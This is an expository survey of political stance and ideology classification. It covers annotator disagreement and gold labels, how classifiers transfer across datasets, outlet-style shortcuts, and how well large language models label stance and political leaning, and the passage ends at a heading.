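Dataset makers usually publish one gold label per text. They drop disputed texts, as SemEval-2016 did with its 60% rule, or settle them by majority vote or discussion. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), three researchers labelled bias in news about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Their kappas were between 0.65 and 0.68, and they settled the remaining disputes by discussion. A model's score against the settled labels doesn't show which labels the researchers had disputed.

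Suppose five annotators label 100 posts as for or against Dana Reyes, the invented Senate candidate, and a classifier then labels the same posts.

| Annotators' vote | Posts | Classifier matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 50 | 48 |
| 4–1 | 20 | 16 |
| 3–2 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

With majority voting, all 100 posts stay in the test set and the classifier's accuracy is 0.82. A rule that requires at least 75% agreement removes the 30 posts with a 3–2 vote. The same classifier then labels 64 of the remaining 70 posts correctly, which raises its accuracy to 0.91.

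Majority voting keeps the difficult posts but hides how uncertain their labels are. If the public would divide on each post as the annotators did, 60% of people would side with the majority on a 3–2 post. A new panel of five would then reach the opposite verdict on 32% of 3–2 posts and 6% of 4–1 posts, changing about 11 of the 100 gold labels. Even a classifier that always gave the public's most common answer would match only about 89 of the new panel's labels. The classifier in the table is 18 points below a perfect score but only about 7 below this more realistic ceiling. Estimating the ceiling requires the vote counts, which a file containing only the gold labels omits.

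Real datasets also have a ceiling on how often people match the gold labels. Luo and colleagues estimated that people matched the labels in their dataset 71% of the time. Their classifier, built on the older language model BERT, matched 75%. Some of its "errors" were answers that many people would have given, so the 25% error rate does not mean that a quarter of the task remained unsolved.

Removing texts that annotators disagree on doesn't always raise a model's score much. When Shen and Rosé kept only the 459 pairs of posts on which at least 75% of workers agreed, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.62. But their BERT-based model's F1 score against the workers' answers rose only from 56.8 to 58.6, so disputed pairs were not the main source of the model's errors. Filtering can also change the mix of labels, since many disputes are about whether a text takes a side at all.

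### Noise or information?

Many dataset makers treat disagreement as noise around a correct label, and expect more annotators, better instructions or a statistical correction to bring the gold label closer to it. *Investigating User Radicalization* (2022) supports this approach for a stance dataset of online conversations, where majority votes by non-experts were comparable in quality to expert labels.

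The 2017 ConStance model by Joseph and colleagues also assumes that each user has a true stance, that the context shown to a worker can distort it, and that the worker can then misread it. The model estimates both kinds of error from the conflicting labels while learning to classify users. Its average F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the best classifier trained on majority votes.

The opposing view is that disagreement is worth recording, because reasonable people read some texts differently. A dataset can keep a distribution of labels for each text, so that a 3–2 vote on a post becomes 60% "for" and 40% "against". A classifier would score highest by giving those same probabilities, and lower if it were certain of "for". Luo and colleagues published the raw judgments and an estimated distribution for each statement. Training on those distributions instead of single labels significantly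 improved their classifier's accuracy on validation data.

Whether disagreement between annotators is noise or useful information depends on what the label is supposed to record. A user in 2016 either supported Trump or didn't, so an annotator's guess can be wrong, and researchers can check it against voter records or surveys. Whether an article sounds left-leaning depends on the reader. If 60% of readers say it does, treating "left" as the only correct answer discards the other readers' judgments, which are part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

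### Datasets that keep disagreement

*SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) records each annotator's uncertainty as well as disagreement between annotators. The dataset has 7,516 pairs in nine languages, each made up of a tweet containing a possible rumor and a reply to it. Native speakers labelled each reply as confirming, rejecting, questioning or merely commenting on the tweet, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If the rating was 3 or lower, they had to give a second-choice label or say that they were too uncertain to choose one. Two people labelled each pair, and a third also labelled it if their first choices differed. Judging by the number of annotations, this happened for roughly 40% of the pairs.

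Annotators gave a secondary label in 26% of their judgments. Li and colleagues measured agreement with cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers and is 1 when they have the same proportions. With first choices only, two annotators score 1 if they chose the same label and 0 if they didn't, so the average of 0.49 means they agreed 49% of the time, with no correction for chance. Including secondary labels and confidence raised the average to 0.60.

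The rise comes from pairs of annotators whose first choices differ but whose answers partly overlap. If one annotator is torn between "rejecting" (0.6) and "comment" (0.4) and another is sure of "comment", their similarity is 0.55 instead of 0. The increase wasn't guaranteed, because expressing doubt can also lower the similarity of two annotators with the same first choice. If the second annotator had been sure of "rejecting", the similarity would have dropped from 1 to 0.83.

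Li and colleagues provide eight ways to combine the judgments. Three produce a single label: a plain majority vote, a vote weighted by confidence, and a weighted vote that includes second choices. The other five produce distributions, and one of these adjusts for differences in how annotators use the confidence scale.

The language models Li and colleagues tested scored about 0.1 higher when a match with the second-choice label also counted as correct. The macro-F1 of Gemma2-9B, a small model from 2024, rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Allowing two right answers makes any test easier, though Li and colleagues say the increase shows the importance of accepting annotators' uncertainty. A stronger test would compare the models' probabilities with the annotators' distributions. They didn't do this because they knew of no accepted way to prompt a language model for a distribution.

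Estimating a label distribution reliably also requires many annotators. A 3–2 vote is statistically compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of people choosing the majority label. With two or three annotators per item, as in SCRum-9, the votes alone give an even less precise estimate, though second choices and confidence ratings partly compensate.

The distribution also depends on who the annotators are. On a panel with one Democrat, one independent and one Republican, the Republican's label can't change a majority vote when the other two agree. In *Hope vs. Hate*, models that classified from instructions alone scored lower against Republicans' labels than against those of the other two groups, a difference that a single gold label would have hidden. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* argues for collecting annotators' demographic information whatever the task. If a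 dataset includes each annotator's party and raw labels, other researchers can score a model against each group separately or reweight the labels to match a particular population.

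## How well classifiers transfer between datasets

Most published scores come from testing a classifier on texts from the same dataset it was trained on. The same people or rating company labelled the training and test texts, which usually share outlets, topics and a period. A classifier is likely to score lower on out-of-distribution texts, such as posts about a new candidate or articles from a newspaper that no dataset includes. Researchers have measured this drop in several ways, which don't all test the same thing.

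### Four test designs

The simplest way to measure transfer is to train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another. The datasets can differ in many ways at once, including their topics, platform, annotators and the meaning of their labels, so a low score shows that the classifier transfers poorly but not why.

Researchers with many datasets can train a classifier on all but one and test it on the one left out. This resembles training on every public dataset in order to label new texts. The training data is more varied than a single dataset, but the left-out dataset can still differ from it in all the ways that two single datasets can differ.

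Holding out a target is a smaller change, because the classifier trains on posts about some targets and labels posts about another, often from the same platform and with the same annotation rules. Allaway and McKeown distinguish two versions of this test. In cross-target stance detection, researchers choose training topics related to the new one, so they must know how the topics are related. In what Allaway and McKeown call zero-shot stance detection, the new topics can be anything. Their classifiers still train on labelled examples of other topics, so the term means something different from zero-shot classification with a language model.

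Researchers can split a news dataset by outlet, putting all of an outlet's articles in either the training data or the test data. A classifier then cannot succeed by recognizing an outlet whose usual label it has learned.

### Stance across datasets

Gera and Neal (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of Stance Detection Approaches and Datasets*, noted that nobody had yet compared how well stance methods worked across datasets. Ng and Carley (2022), in *Is my stance the same as your stance?*, trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, using seven public datasets of 297 to 48,284 English tweets each. The average F1 score was 0.33. Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about the same, but the comparison is rough because labels in real datasets are not equally common.

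Ng and Carley then trained one model on the pooled datasets, which raised the average to 0.69. The model was apparently trained on part of every dataset. If so, the score shows that one model can handle seven datasets when it has examples from all of them, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on an eighth. In the 16-dataset study by Hardalov and colleagues, leaving a dataset out of the training data lowered the average from 65.55 to 49.20 at best. A similar drop would lower the pooled model's average from 0.69 to about 0.53.

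Inconsistent annotation is one suspected cause of the poor transfer. Ng and Carley found inconsistent labels within and between datasets, and found that texts with different stances were hard to tell apart. When two datasets label the same kind of tweet differently, a classifier that has learned the first one perfectly will make errors on the second, and more training data from the first can't fix this. For example, a tweet that deplores a merger but expects it to happen counts as "support" in Will-They-Won't-They, but would count as "against" in a dataset that labels approval of the merger.

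Ng and Carley also tried to find out how many labelled texts from a new dataset a pooled model needs to work well on it. Performance followed no clear pattern as they added texts, so they couldn't identify a minimum. A researcher with a new topic therefore can't assume that a fixed number of labelled posts will be enough, and has to label a test set to check whether the classifier works.

### Stance toward new targets

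Results for held-out targets are mixed. In the 2016 SemEval contest, a classifier trained on five other targets did slightly worse on tweets about Trump than a baseline that always answered "against". *Detecting Dissonant Stance in Social Media* (2022) reports more encouraging results on a related task, deciding whether one statement conflicts with another. Models trained on eight other topics did as well as models trained only on the target topic, and performance kept improving as topics were added, up to about 32.

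However, *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection* (2024) found no benefit from training on more topics on seven datasets. A modelling choice that improved results on one dataset often didn't on another. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their hypotheses and methods before running the tests.

A contest on Arabic tweets tested whether a classifier does better when the new target resembles an old one (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026, *StanceEval 2026*). In the first of its two tracks, teams had training tweets about Covid-19 vaccines, digital transformation and women's empowerment, and classified 352 tweets about women driving. In the second, they trained on the tweets about vaccines and digital transformation, tuned on those about women's empowerment, and classified 644 tweets about electric cars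 and a three-term school year.

Scores were higher on the unrelated targets. MARBERT, a BERT-style model for Arabic, scored 0.72 on them and 0.65 on women driving, while the winning scores were 0.94 and 0.90. These scores use the SemEval measure, which averages F1 for "favor" and "against". Albalawi and colleagues suggest that the unrelated targets were easier. Seven in ten tweets about the school year opposed it, often bluntly, while tweets about women driving were evenly divided and contained more sarcasm and conditional support. This difference in difficulty could hide any benefit from training on a related target, so the contest can't show whether it helps.

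Razan Alsulieman, a contest participant, concluded that checking a classifier during tuning on held-out tweets about the training targets substantially overestimated its performance on tweets about women driving. Holding out all the tweets about one target gave a more reliable estimate.

### Political leaning across datasets

Volf and Simko ran the broadest tests for political leaning, using the 12 American datasets they had collected. They trained a separate classifier on each dataset, with at most 2,000 texts and equal numbers from each class, and tested it on every dataset. They did this with three general-purpose pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and with POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa that Liu and colleagues had trained further on political news.

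POLITICS did best. On the seven datasets with a center class, it averaged an F1 of 81.1 on unseen texts from the dataset it was trained on and 46.4 on the other datasets. The general-purpose models averaged between 71 and 75 on the same dataset and between 36 and 39 on the others. Guessing among three classes would score about 33. A high score on the same dataset did not mean good transfer. When trained on BIGNEWS, POLITICS scored 89.7 on that dataset and 38.4 on the others. When trained on Qbias, whose texts are short and hard to classify, it scored only 51.1 on that dataset but 48.3 on the others.

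On the five datasets without a center class, POLITICS averaged 88.0 when tested on the dataset it was trained on and 62.8 when tested on other datasets. The other three models fell to between 49 and 52 on other datasets, about the same as random guessing.

Next, Volf and Simko dropped two datasets that overlapped heavily with others and trained on all but one of the remaining ten. With 2,000 texts from each dataset, POLITICS averaged 60.8 on the dataset left out. They then raised the sample to 10,000 texts per dataset, tuned the training settings and added a larger model, DeBERTa large. DeBERTa large averaged 66.2 on the left-out dataset, against 64.1 for POLITICS.

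They also trained DeBERTa large on all ten datasets at once. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much each score depends on having training texts from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | F1 with the dataset in training | F1 with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baly's articles | 3 | 89.0 | 64.3 |
| BIGNEWS | 3 | 88.6 | 52.0 |
| CommonCrawl news | 3 | 88.9 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4 political bias | 3 | 86.9 | 46.0 |
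| Qbias | 3 | 57.9 | 42.3 |
| Party platforms | 2 | 85.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4 political ideologies | 2 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| Media political stance | 2 | 93.1 | 77.9 |
| Political podcasts | 2 | 99.8 | 91.2 |
| Political tweets | 2 | 82.1 | 71.3 |

The average of 66.2 combines very different results for two-class and three-class datasets. Leaving a dataset out of training lowers the average score from 92.0 to 82.3 for two-class datasets and from 82.3 to 50.1 for three-class datasets, a drop three times as large. A likely reason is that "center" means different things in different datasets, so what a classifier learns about it from four of them may be wrong for the fifth. Three-class tasks are also harder to begin with, but that doesn't explain the larger drop.

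POLITICS scores lower than DeBERTa large overall because of the two-class datasets. On the left-out datasets with a center class, it averages 54.1 and scores higher than DeBERTa large. One of these datasets, BIGNEWS, wasn't really new to POLITICS, because Liu and colleagues had already trained the model on BIGNEWS articles. Without BIGNEWS, POLITICS still leads by about 52 to 50.

Even these left-out scores are favorable. Volf and Simko saved copies of each model during training, called checkpoints, and kept the one that did best on up to 1,000 labelled examples from the left-out dataset. They didn't reuse those examples in the final test, but someone with only unlabelled articles couldn't choose a checkpoint this way. They had also chosen the training settings that gave the best score on Baly's dataset when it was left out, which may partly explain why it has the highest left-out score of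 the three-class datasets.

Classifiers that detect whether a text is political transfer well between datasets. One BERT classifier averaged 97.6 on the datasets it had trained on and 93.3 on the one left out of training. Political topics have a recognizable vocabulary whatever the source, and most of the test sets contain only political or only non-political texts.

### Duplicate articles

A transfer test can also give too high a score if the two datasets share articles. To find duplicates, Volf and Simko stripped each text down to its letters and compared titles. Where a title was missing, they searched one text for a 50-character slice from the middle of the other. This search can produce false matches when two articles quote the same sentence, so the counts are estimates.

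The two Webis datasets share 5,132 texts. Baly's dataset contains 42% of the articles in the smaller one (2,716) and 50% of those in the larger (3,824). Other pairs of political-leaning datasets overlap by at most 4%.

Suppose a classifier trained on Baly's articles correctly labels 90% of its training articles and 50% of new ones. If half the articles in another dataset are duplicates of those training articles, its accuracy on that dataset will be 70%. Treating this as a transfer result would overstate the classifier's accuracy on new articles by 20 percentage points.

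Volf and Simko tested a publicly available classifier trained on Baly's dataset. It scored 75 on the Webis dataset that is half duplicates, compared with 46 on Qbias and 54 on BIGNEWS. Duplicates probably raised the Webis score, but they can't fully explain it, because the classifier scored only 65 on a sample of Baly's own dataset. Duplicates probably mattered little in the tests where POLITICS scored 46.4, because each classifier had trained on at most 2,000 texts, too few to include most of the duplicates.

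Volf and Simko left both Webis datasets out of their later tests, which removed the duplicate articles. But the remaining news datasets all take their labels from AllSides and probably cover many of the same newspapers, so a classifier could do well on a left-out dataset by recognizing outlets from the datasets it was trained on. Volf and Simko acknowledge that their final models may have learned the characteristics of outlets and that they haven't tested for this extensively.

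### Outlet style as a shortcut

Recognizing an outlet instead of judging its politics is an example of shortcut learning. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news dataset, describes shortcut learning as relying on rules that work on the benchmark but fail when the data change. It recommends checks that take little effort, such as training a classifier on the metadata alone. If that classifier does well, the benchmark needs scrutiny.

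Baly and colleagues measured the outlet shortcut by training BERT on their two versions of the training data. Its accuracy on the 1,200 test articles was 79.83% when the training data included other articles from the same 12 outlets and 36.75% when it didn't. Giving every article the most common label would have been 41.67% accurate.

In a separate test, BERT identified which of 73 outlets had published an article 80.12% of the time, even with outlet and author names removed. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, lost less accuracy than BERT when tested on outlets absent from its training data, falling from 66.17% to 32.30%. This fits an earlier finding on propaganda detection, cited by Baly and colleagues, that performance on unfamiliar sources drops more for more powerful models. Such models learn the task better, but they also more readily learn the shortcut of recognizing the source.

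Baly and colleagues then tried three remedies on the split by outlet.

| BERT on outlets absent from training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 36.75 |
| Adversarial adaptation | 46.22 |
| Triplet loss | 51.41 |
| Triplet loss plus descriptions of the outlet's Twitter followers | 72.00 |

Adversarial adaptation adds a second classifier that tries to guess the outlet from BERT's internal representation of the article. BERT trains to minimize

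leaning loss − 0.7 × outlet loss

where each loss measures how badly the corresponding classifier does. The minus sign means that BERT gains by making the outlet harder to guess, while the first term keeps the information that helps to predict leaning. Baly and colleagues tried weights between 0 and 1 and got the best results with 0.7.

The triplet method trains BERT on groups of three articles about the same topic before it learns the labels. Each group has an anchor, a "positive" article with the same leaning from a different outlet, and a "negative" article with a different leaning from the same outlet. The loss is

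max(D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + margin, 0)

where D is the distance between two articles in BERT's internal representation. The loss reaches zero only when the positive article is closer to the anchor than the negative one by at least the margin. Articles with the same leaning therefore move together even if their outlets have different styles.

This method needs pairs of articles from the same outlet with different labels, but only 1,080 articles in the dataset have a label that differs from their outlet's. Each of the 35,017 triplets must contain at least one of these articles, so each article appears in at least 32 triplets on average. If many of the 1,080 articles are columns by writers whom AllSides rates separately, BERT may partly be learning to tell columnists from reporters.

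The third remedy adds information from outside the article. Baly and colleagues collected the self-descriptions of up to 1,000 Twitter followers of each outlet and gave the classifier a numerical summary of them. With the summary alone and no article text, accuracy reached 62.69%, because an outlet's followers reveal its politics and most article labels match the outlet's. The followers would suggest the wrong label for a conservative column in a liberal newspaper. BERT's 51.41% is the better measure of how well it classifies text from an unfamiliar outlet, and it is about 10 points above the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

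These figures are imprecise because the test set has only 12 outlets and Baly and colleagues trained each model only once. Getting one outlet entirely right instead of entirely wrong changes the accuracy by about 8 points. The 43-point drop between the two splits is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the first two remedies could be.

### Topic, period and type of author

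A classifier can also learn to recognize an article's topic instead of its position. If most training articles about illegal border crossings come from the right, it may label any article on the subject as right-leaning, including one that argues for open borders. The balance of topics in Baly's dataset limits this problem, unlike in datasets that collect whatever outlets publish.

Classifiers make similar mistakes on texts written after their training data. A classifier trained on American news from before 2016 could learn that attacks on free-trade deals come mainly from the left, and would then mislabel many of Trump's supporters. New names and slogans are also a problem, because the training texts contain no evidence about which side uses them.

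*Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) showed that accuracy depends on the type of author. According to Volf and Simko's summary, classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on politicians and politically vocal users but barely 65% of the time on ordinary users. Most people, unlike politicians, don't constantly write about politics or repeat a party's phrases. The paper's methods are out of date, but the problem remains for any dataset labeled by the author's party, since the authors in such datasets are mostly politicians.

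Classifiers also transfer poorly from one kind of text to another. Volf and Simko cite 2017 work by Yan, Lavoie and Das, whose classifiers did well within congressional records, media websites and wikis but transferred very poorly between them. Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, point out that a news article can quote partisan language without endorsing it, or take a clear position on an issue without sounding partisan. A classifier trained to tell left from right using politicians' speeches could misjudge both kinds of article.

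### Whether large language models narrow the gap

A large language model that works from an instruction alone has no training dataset to learn shortcuts from, so it has no score on familiar data to compare with its scores elsewhere. It can still do badly on every dataset. The useful comparison is on texts unfamiliar to both the language model and a fine-tuned classifier, which is trained on labelled examples.

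For stance, language models now usually do better in that comparison. The StanceEval contest provides the clearest figures because none of its test targets appeared in the training data. Its scores again use the SemEval measure.

| System | Women driving | Electric cars and school year |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned BERT-style baseline | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Best language model baseline, instruction only | 0.74 | 0.75 |
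| Contest winner | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The language model baseline, Qwen 2.5, dates from 2024, and its lead on the second track is small. The winners used newer models and more elaborate methods. On women driving, the winning team combined the votes of six language models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude. The winner on the other targets gave Google's Gemma 4 each tweet with similar labelled examples, and combined Gemma's answers with those of two smaller fine-tuned language models.

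Some teams also used information that wouldn't be available outside a contest. The team that won on the women driving target used its leaderboard scores to work out which kinds of mistakes it was making, then adjusted its answers. The fourth-placed team on the other targets adjusted its predictions to match the published number of tweets in each class. The official measure also leaves out the "none" class, where progress was much weaker. The published scores imply that the winner's F1 for "none" was about 0.20 on women driving, compared with 0.76 for the winner on the other targets.

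Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on VAST and on the Chinese conversations of ZS-CSD, and fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on each dataset. On VAST, where some test topics also occur in the training data, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6, with a macro-F1 of 79.9 against 78.1. On ZS-CSD, where every test target is new, GPT-5.6 scored 73.6 and the fine-tuned model 60.9. The best model in the original 2025 ZS-CSD paper reached 43.8. New targets may not fully explain the reversal, because the conversations are also harder to follow and GPT-5.6 is a far stronger model. A cleaner test would compare one model with and without fine-tuning, on targets from the same dataset that do and don't appear in the training data.

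In two studies, the classifier that scored best on texts like its training data was not the best on other texts. In *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse* (2025), a fine-tuned RoBERTa beat every language model at recognizing populist statements in Trump's campaign speeches. On a small set of European speeches, its score dropped considerably, and Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 did about 10% better. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) reports that DeBERTa large was best on texts like its training data, with an F1 of 0.84, while Google's small Gemma 2 models were best on newspapers and tweets.

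The evidence on classifying American news articles by leaning is less favorable to language models. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 12,000 of Baly's articles, giving each model a few labelled examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with a macro-F1 of 46.2, and GPT-5 reached 44.8. Volf and Simko trained DeBERTa large, a far smaller model, on data that excluded Baly's dataset, and it scored 64.3 on that dataset.

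That comparison favors DeBERTa. Volf and Simko chose its settings and checkpoint using Baly's articles, and it had trained on other news datasets with AllSides labels, probably including articles from many of the same outlets. It could therefore have learned which label AllSides gives to which style of newspaper. Claude and GPT-5 had only a few examples and had to classify each article mainly from its text, which often doesn't contain the reason for the label. Stronger models have since replaced both, but they would have the same problem with those articles.

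Fine-tuning a language model also raises its score on these labels. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, fine-tuning raised the macro-F1 of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 50.1 to 72.5. If the training and test articles came from the same outlets, part of that gain probably comes from recognizing the outlets, as with BERT.

Holding out an outlet is also harder with a language model, which was probably trained on articles from every major newspaper and on discussions of their politics. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) describes withholding the outlet's name from GPT models for this reason. This prevents a model from using the name to label an article, but it may still identify the outlet by its style. A stricter test would use outlets founded after the model's training data ends, with labels from people who read the articles without knowing where they came from.

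## Language models as stance and ideology classifiers

GPT-5.6 matched the gold label on 78.5% of VAST's test examples when given only an instruction and definitions of three labels. Li and colleagues ran this test in autumn 2026, along with four other models that had no training for the task and two small ones that they fine-tuned on each dataset. Jev, one of those four, picks from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. The costs are for labelling all 3,006 VAST examples.

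| Model | VAST, macro-F1 | ZS-CSD, macro-F1 | Cost on VAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | $3.90 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | $0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | $4.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 | $0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 | $0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 79.9 | 60.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 74.5 | 56.1 | – |

On VAST's newspaper comments, all seven models score within about six points of each other. On the Chinese conversations of ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 leads Qwen3.8-Flash by 20 points, mainly because it is much better at telling support from opposition. GPT-5.6 confused the two in 35 of 2,584 examples, compared with 101 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 462 for Qwen3.8-Flash.

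These scores may understate what the models can do. Li and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the four general-purpose models and sent GPT-5.6 up to 100 texts in a single request. Stronger models have come out since.

Recent studies of political leaning have used older models. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), five models from 2024 and 2025 rated the partisanship of 250 news segments that people had also rated. The ratings by GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accounted for 82% to 84% of the variance in the average human rating. Those by two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1, accounted for about 75%.

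This looks much better than language models' scores on Baly's articles, but the human ratings here describe the segments themselves, not the outlet. Also, if the measure comes from a line fitted through the ratings, as is usual, a model that placed every segment too far left by the same amount would still get a perfect score.

### Instructions, examples and answers

A request to classify a post about Dana Reyes, the invented Senate candidate, contains the task, the target, the text, a definition of each label and the answer format. Li and colleagues define "favor" as support or approval and "against" as opposition, rejection or criticism. Without such definitions, the request leaves unclear what the dataset's makers meant by "neutral".

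The wording of a question can change a model's answers. In *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL*, Aiyappa, Senthilmani and colleagues (2024) tested this open Google model from 2022 with six questions and nine versions of the instruction for each. Some questions asked whether it was true that a tweet was "in favor of" the target, "against" it, "not in favor of" it or "not against" it. A perfectly logical model would do equally well on all four, but FlanT5-XXL's scores differed significantly.

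Part of the problem was that FlanT5-XXL was biased toward some answer words regardless of the tweet. Aiyappa and colleagues measured this bias by leaving out the tweet. After they corrected for it, most differences between the questions were no longer significant. Newer models probably handle negation better, but a researcher can check by asking the same question in several ways.

A prompt can also include labelled examples. Haroon and colleagues used a program to choose these separately for each text. It searched for examples that together covered the names and events in the text, and took equal numbers of liberal, neutral and conservative ones. For a headline about platforms banning a Trump video on Covid-19, it found other headlines about Trump, Covid-19 and social media bans.

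Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, was on average 7 percentage points more accurate with eight examples chosen this way than with eight random ones. The two sets of examples differed in both relevance and balance, so the comparison can't show how much balance contributed. Random examples seem to have been worse than none, as Mistral's accuracy on YouTube titles was 61% without examples and 52% with random ones.

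Researchers can also ask a model to reason before it answers, with mixed results. GPT-4o's accuracy on the YouTube titles fell from 64% to 62% when Haroon and colleagues told it to think step by step. But Lia and colleagues report that Ng and colleagues got their best stance results from prompts that asked for reasoning. The Haroon and Ng studies both used models that predate the ones trained to reason at length, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

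Finally, a program has to turn the reply into a label. A program that only searches for the word "against" would mislabel the reply "This post isn't against Reyes". Some services avoid this by restricting the reply to a list of allowed answers, which is how Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A reply without a valid label usually counts as an error. Li and colleagues had only one such error, when Qwen's content filter rejected a VAST example. Refusals could matter more in a dataset of extremist posts, particularly if they affect one side more than the other.

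### Fine-tuned and entailment models

Fine-tuning often takes thousands of labelled texts, but the resulting classifier can run on a researcher's own computer and won't change unless the researcher changes it, whereas a company can update or withdraw a model that it hosts. However, a fine-tuned classifier may perform much worse than a large language model on new targets, as happened on the ZS-CSD benchmark.

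Entailment models, another kind of small classifier, estimate the probability that a statement follows from a text. To classify the Reyes post, a researcher pairs it with statements such as "The author supports Dana Reyes" and "The author opposes Dana Reyes", and takes the statement with the highest probability. This fits Burnham's definition of stance as the answer to a proposition that a reader would infer. Changing the target only requires new statements, and because the model outputs probabilities, there is no written reply that could be misread.

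In 2024, Burnham and colleagues released Political DEBATE, a family of entailment models based on DeBERTa and trained on more than 200,000 political documents. They reported that the models matched or beat large language models of the time with a tiny fraction of the computation, but that comparison is now dated. A small model also stores less information about people and events than a large one, so it will probably misclassify more tweets that attack Hillary Clinton by mentioning only Benghazi.

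### Reading the text or knowing the outlet

Haroon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Mistral on three datasets: YouTube videos labelled by the politics of the people who shared them, news articles rated individually by Ad Fontes analysts, and articles with AllSides labels. GPT-4o did best. Although the results are from a 2024 model, the study separates the effects of the title, the outlet's name and the examples unusually well.

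| Information given to GPT-4o | YouTube | Ad Fontes | AllSides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 64% | 69% | 50% |
| Title and 12 examples | 69% | 74% | 55% |
| Outlet's name | 63% | 80% | 88% |
| Title and outlet's name | 64% | 78% | 74% |
| Title, outlet's name and 12 examples | 74% | 87% | 87% |

On the AllSides articles, accuracy was 50% with the title alone. Adding 12 examples raised it to 55%, and then adding the outlet's name raised it to 87%. Accuracy was 88% with the outlet's name and no title or examples, so most of the gain on this dataset came from the name.

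Adding the title to the outlet's name lowered accuracy from 88% to 74%. A likely cause is the instruction to label plain titles neutral, since the dataset labels each title by its outlet. The 12 examples raised accuracy to 87%, perhaps by showing GPT-4o that a plain title from a left-wing outlet still counts as liberal.

The text mattered more on the other two datasets. GPT-4o classified 80% of the Ad Fontes articles correctly when given only the outlet's name, and 87% when also given the title and examples. On YouTube, where many channels are too small for a model to recognize, the same additions raised accuracy from 63% to 74%. A domain expert who labelled 561 of the videos agreed with GPT-4o on 79% of them, so some of its apparent errors probably came from the audience-based labels.

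Naming the source can change the label a model assigns. GPT-4o changed its label for a video about Trump from neutral to liberal when told that CNN had published it. Similarly, the label for "Democrats introduce bill to block Trump from holding office" changed from liberal to conservative when Haroon and colleagues named Newsmax as the source.

These changes aren't necessarily mistakes, because a title conveys only part of a video's content and the channel is evidence about the rest. Haroon and colleagues considered the conservative label consistent with the Newsmax video's content. But using the channel's name is a problem when measuring how partisan a channel's videos are, because the label will partly reflect the model's existing associations with the channel.

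Haroon and colleagues tested how GPT-4o handles misleading outlets, using two small samples of videos whose label differed from their channel's. For 21 videos from conservative channels that weren't labelled conservative, GPT-4o was right 45% of the time from the title alone, but got all of them wrong when it was also given the channel. For 40 videos from liberal channels that weren't labelled liberal, accuracy was 63% from the title alone and 66% with the channel.

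In the same test on 98 AllSides articles, GPT-4o labelled every article correctly from the outlet's name alone, which shouldn't be possible if the name is misleading. A change in outlet ratings probably explains this. Haroon and colleagues took the ratings from an AllSides chart that put the Associated Press on the left, but AP articles in the older dataset are labelled center. If GPT-4o considered AP neutral, it would match the older labels without using the article text.

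### Sentiment toward politicians as a cue

Even when the outlet's name is hidden, a model may classify an article by how warmly it treats particular politicians rather than by the position it takes. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* estimated how strongly this cue affects human and model labels on 9,830 AllSides articles. Llama 3.3 first scored each article's sentiment toward its topics from −1 to +1. The study then compared the articles' ideology labels from AllSides, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o-mini and a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

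The statistical model coded left as 0, center as 1 and right as 2. It estimated how far the label moved when sentiment toward a topic rose by one standard deviation, with sentiment toward other topics held fixed. For Donald Trump, more positive sentiment moved the human labels 0.043 to the right, compared with 0.045 for fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's labels and 0.106 for Llama's. Across the partisan topics, sentiment moved the labels from the two models without fine-tuning roughly two to three times as far as it moved the human labels.

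A model can label more articles correctly than another and still rely too heavily on sentiment. Llama had a higher macro-F1 than the original GPT-4o-mini (54.6 against 50.1) but also a larger estimated shift for Trump. Such a model is most likely to fail on an article that criticizes Trump harshly from the right, or one that praises a Democrat for adopting a conservative policy.

Two features of the study may exaggerate the difference between people and models. Llama produced both the sentiment scores and one of the sets of labels, so if it misread an article, both could be skewed in the same direction. And if most AllSides labels are based on the outlet, an article's sentiment would affect them only weakly, even if human readers relied on sentiment as much as the models did. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on those labels could then reduce sentiment's effect on its labels by teaching it to recognize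 outlets.

### Too many neutral answers

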